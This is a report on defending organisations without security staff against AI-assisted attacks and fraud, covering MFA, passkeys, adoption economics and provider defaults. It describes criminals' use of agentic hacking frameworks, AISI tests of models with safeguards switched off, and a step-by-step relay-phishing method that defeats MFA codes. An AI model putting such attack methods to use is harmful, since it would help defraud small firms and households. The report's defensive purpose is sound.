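# Protecting organisations that have no security staff from AI-assisted attacks and fraud

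## Who has no security staff, and how well they are protected now

Most small firms, many local governments and all households have nobody whose job is to look after computer security. They depend on the same email services, laptops and online banks as large companies, and criminals attack them with the same methods. When something goes wrong, an owner, a town clerk or a parent deals with it in between other work. In this report, "organisations with no security staff" covers all three groups, as well as charities. They have different things to lose. A firm pays and is paid by invoice, a council holds its residents' records and pays contractors, and a household can lose its savings in one bank transfer.

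Criminals also attack small businesses. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2025) lists a criminal group, Storm-2126, that operates from South Africa and targets American real estate businesses, law firms and tile companies. At a tile company with six employees, for example, a thief might guess or steal the password to the bookkeeper's mailbox, read her mail for a week and set up a rule that hides certain replies from her. He could then join a real conversation about an invoice, tell the customer that the company has changed banks, and receive the payment himself. Specialists call this business email compromise. It made up only 2% of the threats that Microsoft observed over the year, but it was the outcome in 21% of attacks, ahead of ransomware (malicious software that locks files until the victim pays) at 16%.

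### The basic measures and what each one stops

Five ordinary measures are relevant to a case like this. Specialists call them controls once an organisation has put them in place.

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires something besides a password to log in, such as a code from a phone. It stops a thief who has only the password, which blocks many attacks, including password spraying, in which an attacker tries a few common passwords on thousands of accounts. MFA on the bookkeeper's mailbox would probably have prevented the theft. But MFA that relies on a code is still vulnerable to phishing, which uses deceptive messages to get someone to reveal a password, open a harmful file or send money. Such a message can persuade her to type the code into a false page. A passkey, which is a login key held on a device or in its password manager, prevents this because it works only on the genuine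 site. Attackers then look for ways around the login. Microsoft saw a sharp rise in "device code" phishing, in which the victim enters a code on a real login page and gives the attacker access without a password; 93% of the cases it observed in a year fell in the second half.

Updates fix software flaws that would otherwise let an attacker in without any employee making a mistake. They do not protect against stolen passwords. They are becoming more important because AI tools make it quick and cheap to find machines that have not been updated.

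A backup is a copy of files kept where an intruder in the main system cannot reach it. It does not prevent a break-in, but after a ransomware attack it lets the firm restore its files without paying the ransom. It does not help if the attacker threatens to publish files they have copied.

Three email authentication standards, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, let a receiving mail server check whether a message really comes from the domain it names (the part of the address after the @ sign). The domain's owner also publishes a DMARC policy, which sets out what receivers should do with messages that fail. Receivers act on failures if the policy is "quarantine" or "reject", the two enforcement settings, and do nothing if it is "none". Enforcement stops strangers from sending mail from the tile company's exact domain, but not mail from a lookalike domain with one letter changed. It would not have helped the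 customer in the example, because the fraudulent message came from the company's real mailbox.

The last measure, which needs no technology, is for the customer, before paying a new account, to ring the supplier on a number they already had. This payment check works however convincing the false message is, and it is the only one of the five measures that still protects the customer once the thief is writing from inside the mailbox. For households, it is the main safeguard against authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster tricks the victim into sending the money themselves.

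### What AI has changed for attackers

On 24 November 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's computer security agency, warned that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026) describes attackers' use of "agentic offensive frameworks", programs in which a language model runs hacking tools, reads the results and picks the next step. Developers built them for red teaming, in which companies commission attacks on themselves to test their security. Criminals now run them on cheap open models or on model access bought from illegal resellers. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to the agency, the tools work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn at once from a failed attempt and cost little to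 run. They exploit no new kind of weakness, but they can find in minutes a forgotten access key that might have gone unnoticed for years.

The agency added that good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Its staff handle incidents, and there is little reason to doubt their judgement. But this is less reassuring for a tile company than for a bank, because someone can only remove a forgotten key if they know it exists. According to the warning, the attacks are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, at least until somebody writes a stealthier framework, but detection needs a person or a service that is watching.

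Three weeks earlier the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, had blamed the danger on weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long and that attackers could now find at scale. Officials then pointed to a surge in newly discovered software flaws but conceded that they had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). So the evidence for a rise in attacks is recent, and part of the threat is still a forecast.

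In Japan, reports of personal data leaks through unauthorised access rose sharply in 2026. Companies filed 166 reports in April, 303 in September and 830 in the first sixteen days of October, according to *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a note on recent trends in such leaks from the country's data protection regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission. The daily rate rose from about 10 in September to about 52 in October. The figures are preliminary, and when a company outsources its data handling, both it and the contractor may report the same incident, so one break-in at a cloud provider can produce many reports. The Commission's table gives no causes. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that many of the breaches are "thought" to involve AI, but how much of the increase AI explains is an open question.

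American authorities describe the same pattern. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public warning of 5 December, dates the campaigns to October at the latest. ("Super intelligence" is the term that federal agencies now use for AI, under a presidential order.) According to the FBI, the attackers' tools rapidly link several minor configuration errors until they have administrator control. Much of the activity it lists is simpler, such as probing login pages and spraying passwords, and MFA blocks a good part of that. Local governments are among the targets. According to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said in the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools against federal, state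 and local bodies and critical infrastructure. The FBI advises organisations to revoke stolen credentials automatically and have security personnel review the action afterwards, but a town clerk with no security staff can do neither.

A laboratory test shows more clearly than the incidents how far the tools could go. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has them try to break into simulated company networks. In April 2026 a model completed its simulation of a small, weakly defended company for the first time. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over a much better protected simulated network in every completed run, without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

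This result is not a forecast for next month, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, an error in the set-up gave the models extra starting access, and nobody was defending the network. The lack of defenders seriously limits what the result implies for a large company, but an organisation with no security staff has nobody defending its network either, and that network is usually weaker than the one in the test. The public versions of these models keep their safeguards on, which gives some protection as long as criminals cannot get comparable models without safeguards.

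In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC considers AI unlikely to change attackers' goals and highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their attacks. Most attackers want money. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) attributes at least 52% of attacks with a known motive to extortion or ransomware, and 4% to espionage alone. Someone who attacks for profit compares what each attack costs with what it is likely to bring in. When an attack took hours of skilled work, many small victims were not worth the effort, but cheap automation removes that protection.

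People use the phrase "AI-era defences" for two different things. Some mean old measures such as MFA and updates, which matter more now because attackers find systems without them faster. Others mean new products that run on AI, such as a language model that checks incoming mail for signs of fraud, or an agent that hunts for intruders. The NCSC's warning strongly supports the old measures, but the agency is more guarded about the new products. Its paper *One does not simply defend agentically* states that defenders cannot use AI in the way attackers can, though they could still do much with it. One reason is that an attacker whose tool makes a mistake loses a few cents, while a defender whose tool wrongly shuts down the payroll system has caused an outage. David Chismon, a co-author of the November warning, considers autonomous defence too immature to rely on yet and expects AI to favour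 attackers in the short term.

### The claim that AI phishing works 54% of the time

According to Microsoft's 2025 report, 54% of recipients click on AI-automated phishing emails, against 12% for "standard attempts", and automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. These figures match those in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), a careful but small experiment that supports a narrower conclusion than Microsoft's wording suggests.

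The researchers recruited 101 people through university mailing lists and flyers on and around campuses, offering a $5 gift card. They told them to expect targeted marketing emails and randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. For the automated group, a tool used a language model to search the web for each person's work and interests, then wrote an email to match. Fourteen of about 26 people (54%) clicked. In a second group, the AI drafted the emails and a person could correct them, and 56% clicked. A third group received a message offering research posts, written by human experts, and 54% clicked.

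The 12% comes from the control group, about three clicks among 26 people. They received a spam message taken from the researchers' own inboxes. Mail programs blocked it at first, so the researchers toned it down until every program they tested let it through. It mentioned a research seminar, which made it slightly relevant to students. This is a poor stand-in for "standard" phishing, because ordinary criminals' messages vary widely and filters catch many of them before anyone can click.

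Because the groups were small, the true click rate for the AI emails could be from about 35% to 71%. The participants had signed up to receive unfamiliar emails, which may have made them more likely to click. On the other hand, only 60 of the 101 showed any sign of activity, so some may never have opened the message. Clicking led only to a survey, so nobody lost a password, and the study did not test MFA, passkeys or payment checks, which protect people after they click.

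The AI emails did no better than those of human experts, but they saved labour. In the economic model of Heiding and colleagues, an attacker's expected takings from one email are the payoff from a successful fraud, times the chance of a click, times the chance that a click turns into money. The researchers set the payoff at $136. They had no data on criminals for the last term, so they used a middling rate from legitimate online marketing, 2.35%. An expert's email then brings in an expected $136 × 0.542 × 0.0235, or about $1.73, and the AI's brings in $1.72. But the expert's email takes half an hour, while the AI's takes about a minute of human time and five cents. At American wages, the expert ends up $31 an hour worse off than in an ordinary job, and the AI user $66 an hour better off.

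The model leaves out the work of turning a click into money, so all its profit estimates are probably too high. The "50 times" figure has the same problem, and it also depends on the borrowed conversion rate. The model still shows why attackers need many targets. Once the cost of building the tool is included, an attacker on Russian wages needs 2,859 targets to break even on the most favourable assumption and 54,123 on the least. Nobody would build such a tool to rob one tile company, but that company could easily be on a list of ten thousand.

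The change over time matters more than the click rate in any one experiment. A year earlier, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier, Vishwanath and colleagues, 2023) found that 30–44% of recipients clicked on emails written by GPT-4, compared with 69–79% for emails that people wrote using an expert method. The gap had closed by 2024, and the models in both experiments are now long out of date.

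### How many organisations have the basic measures

Whether a measure protects a population of organisations depends on four shares. Reach is the share of organisations that are offered the measure, activation is the share that have it switched on, upkeep is the share where it still works later, and effect is the share of relevant attacks that it stops. A measure can fail on any of these. For example, strong MFA that few firms turn on has high effect but low activation, and a backup that stopped running last spring without anyone noticing has failed on upkeep.

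Britain has regular evidence on activation from a survey of businesses, charities and educational institutions, commissioned by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office. The research company Ipsos gathered answers for DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) between August and December 2025.

| Measure reported | Businesses | Charities |
|---|---|---|
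| Updated malware protection | 81% | 63% |
| Secure cloud backups | 74% | 57% |
| Password policy | 74% | 56% |
| Network firewalls | 74% | 45% |
| Restricted administrator rights | 73% | 65% |
| Two-factor authentication (MFA) | 47% | 38% |
| Monitoring of users | 30% | 31% |
| Staff training or awareness activities | 19% | 17% |

Several of the measures near the top of the table often come with a computer or a cloud subscription. More than half of businesses lack MFA, the measure that would best protect the bookkeeper's mailbox. But among micro businesses, those with fewer than 10 employees, the share requiring it rose from 35% to 43% in a year, and the share with an outside security provider rose from 39% to 44%.

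Small businesses (10 to 49 employees) did less security planning, reversing the previous year's gains. The share that had carried out a security risk assessment fell from 48% to 41%, the share with a formal security policy from 59% to 52%, and the share with a continuity plan covering cyber attacks from 53% to 44%. The rise in MFA among the smallest firms probably matters more than the fall in risk assessments and policies, because documents do not stop attacks by themselves. The fall in continuity plans is an exception, because a firm needs its plan right after a ransomware attack.

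All of these figures are self-reported. An owner who reports using two-factor authentication may have it on the bank login but not on the mailbox. There is little outside checking. Some 24% of businesses reported technical controls in all five areas covered by Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic security, but only 5% held the certificate. Many of the others may be well set up and see no reason to pay for a certificate, but no assessor has confirmed it.

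Counts of attacks are incomplete in a similar way. DSIT warns that its survey can include only the breaches that organisations noticed and were willing to report. In the survey, 42% of micro businesses reported a breach or attack in the previous twelve months, against 69% of large ones. Large firms are more attractive targets, but they also employ people who notice attacks. If a thief reads a small firm's mail and nobody notices, no count includes it. Police complaints don't solve this. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 115,000 phishing reports in 2019 and 300,000 in 2023, according to figures cited by Heiding and colleagues, but such totals depend on people's readiness to complain as well as on the number of attacks.

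Interviewees told the British researchers that phishing had become easier to carry out and that they thought they were seeing more of it, but the share of businesses reporting phishing fell from 42% to 38% over two years. However, Ipsos finished its fieldwork nine months before the rise that the NCSC describes, and its sample of businesses, charities and educational institutions excludes councils and households.

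## Why protective practices spread slowly

The owner of the six-person tile company could require MFA on her bookkeeper's mailbox this afternoon, probably at no extra charge. Most British firms of that size do not require it. An owner like her may never hear of the measure, hear of it and decide against it, set it up on some accounts and forget the rest, or let it lapse a year later.

### From hearing of a measure to keeping it running

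In a firm this small, security usually falls to the owner, the chief executive or another senior manager. Only 3% of the micro businesses in DSIT's survey put forward somebody in an IT role to be interviewed. When interviewers named official campaigns and guidance, 58% of all businesses recognised at least one, up from 38% a year earlier. Part of the rise may come from two new codes of practice added to the list. Of the businesses that recognised something, 38% had made a change as a result and 46% had done nothing. That means about 22 in every 100 businesses had acted on official advice, including about 13 that had made a technical change such as reconfiguring a firewall.

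Firms that adopt protective practices often do so only partly. SecureWorld's *Survey Reveals the Top Cybersecurity Risks, Challenges for SMBs* (2026) describes a poll of 1,000 American business leaders by the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a non-profit, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Of the firms polled, 86.8% had MFA, but only 51.1% required it on all key accounts. The sample includes firms with up to a thousand staff, which is probably one reason its MFA figure is so far above Britain's 47%. The gap between having MFA and requiring it on all key accounts is the more useful finding, because an attacker's tool that searches exhaustively will find the account without it.

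Upkeep is harder to observe. In the same poll, 88.4% of firms had backups and 61.4% had tested them, so more than a quarter had backups they had never tested. Zou, Roundy and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the Adoption and Abandonment of Security, Privacy, and Identity Theft Protection*, surveyed 902 American adults about 30 recommended practices. Of those asked about automatic updates, 13.3% had stopped using them, and 11.0% had stopped using antivirus software. Across all the practices, the most common reason for stopping was that the practice no longer seemed necessary. Some people had adopted a practice only because of a particular scare, and others found it impractical. Real lapses are probably more common, because the participants were younger and better educated than Americans in general and reported their own behaviour.

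### The owner's calculation

Suppose the owner decides as an economist would. She adopts a measure if

p × L × s > C

where p is the chance of a loss in a given year, L is its size, s is the share of such losses that the measure prevents, and C is what the measure costs her each year in money and time.

The British survey gives a rough idea of p and L. DSIT asked firms that had noticed a breach or attack what the most disruptive one had cost them. The median answer was £0, and the middle half ranged from £0 to £200. Among micro and small firms, the 5% with the highest costs reported £4,000 or more. About 43% of businesses had noticed a breach or attack in the year, so roughly 2% of all businesses had a loss of that size.

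The remaining numbers are illustrative. Suppose MFA prevents half of such losses, and the owner's and her staff's time is worth £20 an hour. Setup takes two hours, or £40. If six people each spend ten seconds a day on the extra step for 230 working days, that takes 3.8 hours, or £77. MFA therefore costs £117 in the first year and is expected to save 0.02 × £4,000 × 0.5 = £40, so on these figures the owner should leave it off. The loss would have to be about £11,700 for MFA to pay for itself in the first year.

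Small changes in the assumptions reverse the answer. If the mail service asks for a code only on a new device, the daily cost nearly vanishes, so MFA breaks even in its first year and saves money afterwards. If cheap automation doubles the chance of an attack, the saving doubles too. The £4,000 is also the minimum loss among the worst-hit firms, and DSIT warns that a survey of this size cannot fully capture rare, very expensive incidents. About 3% of businesses suffered fraud resulting from a breach, and a tenth of those put the cost at £12,000 or more. A firm that could not survive a loss of £30,000 should pay more than the average loss to avoid it, just as it buys fire insurance.

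Few owners work any of this out. They go by what has happened to them and to people they know. Most of those incidents cost nothing, so owners conclude that protection is not worth the trouble, even though a few bad cases push the average loss well above zero.

### Losses that fall on customers and suppliers

The calculation also leaves out losses to others. When a thief in the bookkeeper's mailbox diverts a payment, the customer may lose £20,000, while the tile company loses some days of work and perhaps the customer's business. Economists call a cost that one party's choice imposes on others an externality. Adding the customer's £20,000 to the company's £4,000 raises the expected yearly saving from MFA to 0.02 × £24,000 × 0.5 = £240, about twice what MFA costs. Only £40 of that goes to the tile company, so MFA is worth having for the two firms together but not for the one that has to switch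 it on.

Customers could correct this by asking suppliers about security before paying them, but few do. DSIT found that only 12% of micro businesses, 22% of small ones and 48% of large ones review the risks posed by their immediate suppliers. The size of the losses to other firms is uncertain because firms in the survey estimate their own costs. A payment misdirected through a supplier's compromised mailbox would appear, if at all, as the customer's incident.

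Wendy Nather, a former security chief in both the public and private sectors, has argued that pollution is a better comparison for poor security than the old joke that you need not outrun the bear, only the slower hiker. According to a summary by Jisc, which runs digital infrastructure for British universities and colleges, she pointed out in a conference keynote that even organisations with excellent security suffer from breaches in software or services they did not know they relied on. Her argument gives well-defended organisations a selfish reason to care about those with no security staff, though it does not estimate how much harm spreads this way.

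### Herley's case for ignoring advice

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, applied the same kind of calculation to ordinary computer users and concluded that most of them were right to ignore what experts told them. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, compared the time that advice takes with the time that attacks waste. (His "externalities" are mainly the effort that attacks and advice impose on users, a different thing from the customer's lost £20,000.)

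Herley's main example is the advice to spot phishing by reading web addresses carefully. Earlier research estimated that 0.37% of users fell victim to phishing each year. If each victim spends ten hours sorting out the consequences, the average over all users is 0.0037 × 600 minutes, or 2.22 minutes a year. Checking addresses for a minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, so it would take 164 times as much time as it saved even if it prevented every attack. Including financial losses hardly changes the result, because Herley took American phishing losses to be $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of 180 million adults online, and banks refunded most of it.

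He added that most of the advice does some good, and that nobody should read the paper as encouragement to ignore it. He objected that experts treated users' time as free. He valued an hour from every American adult online at $2.6 billion, using twice the minimum wage. He wanted experts to estimate how many people each attack harms, drop outdated advice, rank the rest, and direct it to the people most at risk.

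The figures are old, and AI has made phishing cheaper, but his example still holds if the risk is much higher. If 3% of users fell victim each year, matching the share of British businesses that suffered a fraud after a breach, the average user would still lose only 18 minutes a year to clean-up. A precaution that takes a minute a day would save as much time as it takes only if 61% of users fell victim every year.

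The argument is weaker when nobody refunds the lost money. The guarantees Herley cites cover transfers that the customer did not authorise, but the tile company's customer sends the payment himself. An average of 33 cents also does not reflect the harm to a household that loses its savings.

His rule also supports some advice, such as the payment check. If a firm gets ten requests a year to pay a new account and each call to the supplier takes five minutes, the calls cost about £17 a year at £20 an hour. If a false request would cost £20,000 and the call always exposes it, the calls are worth making when the yearly chance of receiving a false request is above about 1 in 1,200. The effort is small because it is needed only on the few occasions when something could go badly wrong.

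Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018) tested whether people really reason this way in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*. They gave 150 online workers accounts in a simulated bank, with up to $5 of real money at stake. Each participant was told the risk of being "hacked" (1%, 20% or 50%) and the share of that risk that two-factor authentication would remove (50% or 90%). A program then emptied accounts at random according to those odds. A little over half the participants made the choice that paid best after accounting for the value of their time. People at higher risk switched the protection on more often and also made the best-paying choice more often. But the best single predictor of what participants did was their earlier behaviour, which explained about 35% of the variation, compared with 9–15% for the stated risk and the way the money was presented.

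So people respond to risk, as Herley supposed, and they also stick with their first choice. However, the participants knew the exact odds, which no owner does, and had only $5 at stake. The researchers' projection supports Herley's view that pressing everyone to adopt can cost more than it saves, while adoption by people with high risks or low costs can produce a gain.

### Too much advice, badly ranked

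An owner who wanted to follow Herley's recommendation and do the few things that matter would struggle to find out what they are. Redmiles, Warford and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web*, collected 1,264 documents and extracted 374 different pieces of advice for ordinary users. The US government alone accounted for 205. The 41 security professionals who judged the advice considered 89% of it effective and placed 118 items among the five most important things a user should do.

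That last figure partly reflects the method, because each professional saw an average of about 38 items, one at a time, and nobody had to choose five from the full list. Still, some professionals recommended regular password changes, which official American guidance had already dropped. Ordinary users were no better at ranking the advice, and together they put 146 items in their top three.

In interviews for the British survey, small firms asked for a simple step-by-step guide. The NCSC already publishes a Small Business Guide, but only 13% of micro and small businesses had heard of it.

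### The security poverty line

Some organisations cannot carry out a protective measure even when the owner decides in favour of it. Wendy Nather coined the term "security poverty line" to describe them. In *The Security Poverty Line, and junk food* (2011), she explains that they have little money for IT, so they have no IT staff of their own, or one person who is too busy fixing breakdowns to maintain anything. They depend on outside companies, which end up deciding what risks the organisation takes. They keep old systems running until these fail, and replacing one part disrupts others that nobody remembers setting up.

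Nather found that $2,000 would buy mostly the oldest and least effective kinds of product: firewalls, antivirus software, and a scanner that lists faults the buyer cannot afford to fix. Free open-source software did not solve the problem, because somebody has to know how to install and maintain it, and she doubted that a dentist's office would have such a person. She expected organisations below the line to stay there, doing the minimum that satisfies an auditor, and she wanted manufacturers to secure products before delivering them.

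Later accounts put less weight on money. *Buying down risk* (Herr, Morgus and colleagues, 2022) lists expertise, capability and influence beside budget, and the network company Cisco quotes Nather as saying that an organisation spending millions could still be doing poorly. Prices have also changed since 2011, and a cloud subscription now often includes protection that used to be sold separately. Some organisations still lack the money. A small health and social care firm told the British researchers that it could not simply find £18,000 for new computers. With MFA on a mailbox, though, the owner is much more likely to lack someone who knows which setting to change and what will stop working afterwards than to lack money.

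The poverty line and the adoption calculation call for different remedies. If the tile company's owner has worked out that MFA is not worth £117 to her, a grant or a penalty could change her mind. An owner who wants MFA but has nobody to set it up needs an hour of a technician's time, or a mail service that sets it up for her.

### Why security is a hard innovation to spread

In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), the sociologist Everett Rogers gathered research on how new practices spread among farmers, doctors and others. He came to conclude that a practice spreads faster when it is clearly better than what it replaces, fits people's existing habits, is simple, can be tried on a small scale, and has results that others can see.

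Of the qualities that help a practice spread, security most lacks visible results. A farmer can see that his neighbour's new maize is taller, but the tile company's owner cannot see the break-ins that a neighbouring firm avoided. What she can see may even mislead her. In the American poll that SecureWorld describes, 74.9% of organisations that had suffered a breach had a documented response plan that they followed, against 51.5% of the others. Plans do not cause breaches, but some firms presumably wrote theirs after an attack, and better-run firms may notice more breaches. Zou and colleagues similarly found that victims of identity theft had adopted more protective practices than other people. Many people and organisations are therefore persuaded to protect themselves by a loss of their own.

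In studying how simplicity affects adoption, Zou and colleagues found that the least common practices were those in which a tool needs the user's help every time, such as two-factor authentication and password managers. They had expected the least common to be practices that rely on memory, such as not clicking on strangers' links. On a scale from 0 (not adopted) to 2 (always), practices that run by themselves scored 0.53 higher than those needing the user's help, and practices that rely on memory scored 0.64 higher. The result for memory is less reliable because it depends on claims that are easier to make than to live up to, such as the 94.6% who say they always avoid links from unknown senders. For security practices alone, the advantage of those that rely on memory was not statistically significant.

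MFA is easy to try on a small scale, since the owner can turn it on for one account. Some firms appear to stay at that stage. In the American poll, 35.7% required it for only some accounts.

Whether owners see any advantage depends on what they believe about attackers. *Too small to be a target* (2026), published by auDA, which runs Australia's .au internet addresses, surveyed 408 small businesses and found that one in three considered themselves too small to target. Nearly half thought that if large organisations could not avoid attacks, they had little chance themselves. An owner who holds the first belief sets p close to zero, and one who holds the second does the same to s. Either belief makes any cost look too high. Cheap automation is making the first belief less reasonable. The second was always a poor inference, because large firms face more determined attackers and, according to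 the NCSC's warning, basic measures still stop most AI-assisted attacks.

Indifference only partly explains why protective practices spread slowly, because many owners care about cyber security but do little about it. In DSIT's survey, 72% of businesses called cyber security a high priority for senior managers, and in small firms the person answering was usually the senior manager.

Rogers also stressed that most people take up a practice because somebody they trust recommends it, which helps explain where British firms look for advice. When businesses were asked for their sources, 27% named an outside IT or security supplier and 1% named the NCSC. The 1% figure understates the NCSC's reach, since nearly everyone answered by telephone without a list of options, and 30% recognised the government's Cyber Aware campaign when an interviewer mentioned it. Some suppliers may also be passing on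 the NCSC's advice. Among micro businesses, the next most common sources were online searches (4%) and the bank (2%). One proprietor had asked his grandchildren, who were "way beyond me and go too deep". A competent supplier that turns on MFA for all its customers therefore protects firms that would not have acted on a leaflet.

### Comparing measures by reach, activation, upkeep and effect

Because owners drop out along the path, one way to compare measures is to multiply the four shares (reach, activation, upkeep and effect). The result is a rough estimate of the share of all relevant attacks that a measure stops across a population. The invented figures below compare a passkey that customers may choose to set up with a weaker login code that a mail provider turns on for them.

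| Share | Optional passkey | Default login code |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 100% | 80% |
| Activation | 10% | 90% |
| Upkeep | 90% | 95% |
| Effect | 95% | 50% |
| Product | 8.6% | 34.2% |

The passkey is almost twice as effective as the code at stopping an attack, but the code stops four times as many attacks because it is much more widely used. The passkey would need an activation rate of 40% to stop as many. Doubling activation from 10% to 20% would be a great success for a campaign, but the passkey would still stop only half as many attacks as the code.

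Each percentage has to be of the organisations remaining after the previous step, but published figures often are not calculated this way. In the American poll, 88.4% of firms had backups and 61.4% had tested them, both as percentages of all firms asked. Multiplying the two gives 54%, which is too low, because 61.4% is already the share of all firms that had tested their backups. Among firms with backups, 69% (61.4 ÷ 88.4) had tested them.

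Even with the right shares, multiplying them gives a misleading result when the adopters are not typical. Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson found that people at higher risk were more likely to switch protection on. Suppose the 10% of firms that choose the passkey are law firms and estate agents that receive 40% of the attacks. The passkey then stops 34.2% of attacks (0.40 × 0.90 × 0.95), the same as the default code. If the adopters are instead cautious firms that are seldom attacked, the figure falls below 8.6%. Targeting a measure at exposed organisations can therefore make up for low activation, but only if those organisations can be identified.

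A measure's effect also changes as it spreads. Attackers have little reason to work around a login code that one in ten customers uses, but a strong reason once nearly everybody has it, as the rise in device-code phishing suggests. An effect estimated from early adopters will then be too high for the whole population. The shares of attacks that two measures stop also can't simply be added together. Two measures that each stop 34% of attacks would together stop 56% if they worked independently, but only 34% if they stopped the same attacks.

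The product counts attacks, not the money owners lose. The default code might stop thousands of attempts to send spam from small firms' mailboxes but miss a thief who is already in the bookkeeper's account. A payment check that few firms make would score badly in the table but could prevent the largest single loss the tile company will ever face.

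## Multi-factor authentication: what happened when providers turned it on

Google, Microsoft and GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, all offered MFA as an option before they began turning it on for people or requiring it. The effect on how many people use MFA is clear, but the effect on security is harder to judge because the published figures range from 50% fewer compromised accounts to a 99.22% lower risk of compromise.

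### How codes, prompts and passkeys work

Suppose the tile company's bookkeeper protects her mailbox with a text-message code. After she types her password, the mail service texts a random number to her phone, and she enters it on the login page. An authenticator app generates the code on her phone instead. During set-up, the app and the service store the same secret. At each login, both combine it with the current time to calculate a short code, which usually changes every 30 seconds, and the service checks that the codes match.

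With an app prompt, the service sends a notice to the user's phone and she approves it. A thief with her password used to be able to keep sending prompts until she tapped "approve" to make them stop. To prevent this, Microsoft now displays a number on the login page that she has to enter in the app.

Codes and prompts both fail against a fake login page that relays everything to the real one:

1. The bookkeeper follows a link to a page that looks like her mail login and types her password.
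2. The attacker's program enters the password on the real login page.
3. The real service sends her a code or a prompt. She expects one, because she thinks she is logging in.
4. She types the code into the fake page, and the program copies it to the real one. If the service uses a number and a prompt, the program copies the number from the real page to the fake page, and she enters it in her app.
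5. The real service accepts the login and gives the attacker's program a session cookie, a small piece of data that keeps a browser logged in.

When a user registers a passkey with a mail service, her laptop or phone creates a pair of matching keys. The private key stays on the device or in her password manager, and the service keeps the public key. At login, the service sends a random number and the browser gives the device the site's address. She unlocks the passkey with a fingerprint or PIN, the device signs the number with the private key, and the service checks the signature with the public key. On a lookalike site, the device finds no passkey for that address and signs nothing. She has no code to type, so she cannot give one away, and she needs no password because a passkey combines something she has with a fingerprint or PIN.

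This protection is only as good as the weakest login method the account still accepts. A fake page can claim that the passkey is not working and ask for a texted code instead. Account recovery creates a similar gap. Büttner and Gruschka (2024), in *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings*, scored the settings of 94 Google users and found that no account reached their highest security level, mostly because an attacker could get in through a recovery email address. They gave every recovery address the lowest score without knowing how well its owner protected it, so their result is pessimistic.

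### How few people chose it

Büttner and Gruschka cite a 2015 study in which 6.39% of Gmail users had MFA turned on, and a Google researcher's figure of 10% for 2018. Uptake was similarly low among business customers. Weinert, who ran identity security at Microsoft, wrote in *Introducing security defaults* (2020) that on the most optimistic measure about 9% of organisational users ever used MFA, despite "marketing, tweeting, and shouting from the rooftops". He expected small businesses to leave their security settings alone until they were hacked.

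By January 2023, 68% of the 94 Google users had at least one MFA method. They reported what they saw in their account settings, which is better evidence than memory, but the sample was small and came from an online research panel. Büttner and Gruschka had expected an increase because Google had begun enrolling people automatically in the meantime. *Identity theft and societal acceptability of electronic identity in Europe* (2024) reports that 79% of the Europeans and Americans surveyed said they used two-step login for web services. The researchers had assumed a much lower figure, and nobody checked the answers.

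### Google and Microsoft change the default

In 2021, Google enrolled more than 150 million people in its 2-Step Verification and required it for over 2 million people who publish videos on YouTube. *Making you safer with 2SV* (Kim, 2022) told everyone else to turn it on themselves or Google would do it for them.

Microsoft began with its consumer accounts, for services such as Xbox and Hotmail. It made people register a second factor, asked for it when a login looked risky, and forced a password change when it found that criminals had their password. Weinert reported that the rate of compromised accounts fell sixfold between 2014 and 2019.

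In October 2019 Microsoft introduced security defaults, a package for organisations. It makes every user register for MFA and asks administrators for it at each login. It asks other users mostly when they use a new device or app, which keeps down the daily cost that made MFA not worthwhile in the tile company's first calculation. The package also blocks older mail programs and login methods that cannot ask for a second step. By January 2020 more than 60,000 new organisations had it, and a few hundred had opted out, mostly to write more detailed rules with a paid feature called Conditional Access.

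Organisations that had signed up before October 2019 did not get the package until 2022. In *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World*, Weinert (2022) announced that Microsoft would extend it to 60 million more accounts. An administrator could accept at once, wait up to 14 days or opt out. Each user then had another 14 days to register, so a mailbox could go without a second sign-in step for four weeks after the first prompt. In *Update to security defaults*, Gupta (2024) announced that Microsoft would remove the registration delay from 2 December 2024 for new organisations and from January 2025 for existing ones. A note in Microsoft's documentation gives 29 July 2024 instead. Gupta's dates are more likely to be right, because in October she described the change as still to come.

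The 2022 extension went first to organisations that had never used security defaults or Conditional Access and had no old mail programs in use. Leaving out firms with old programs avoided cutting off their email. But firms still running Office 2010 because nobody has time to replace it are the kind that most need the protection, and the default was least likely to reach them. A default also covers only the provider's own logins, which is partly why fewer than half of British businesses reported using MFA six years after Microsoft's change.

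Microsoft made MFA compulsory for the most sensitive work, which is making changes on its administration pages. trackr.live's *Microsoft’s passwordless-by-default shift* dates the requirement to October 2024 and reports no opt-out, even for the spare accounts that organisations keep for emergencies.

### GitHub's compulsory rollout

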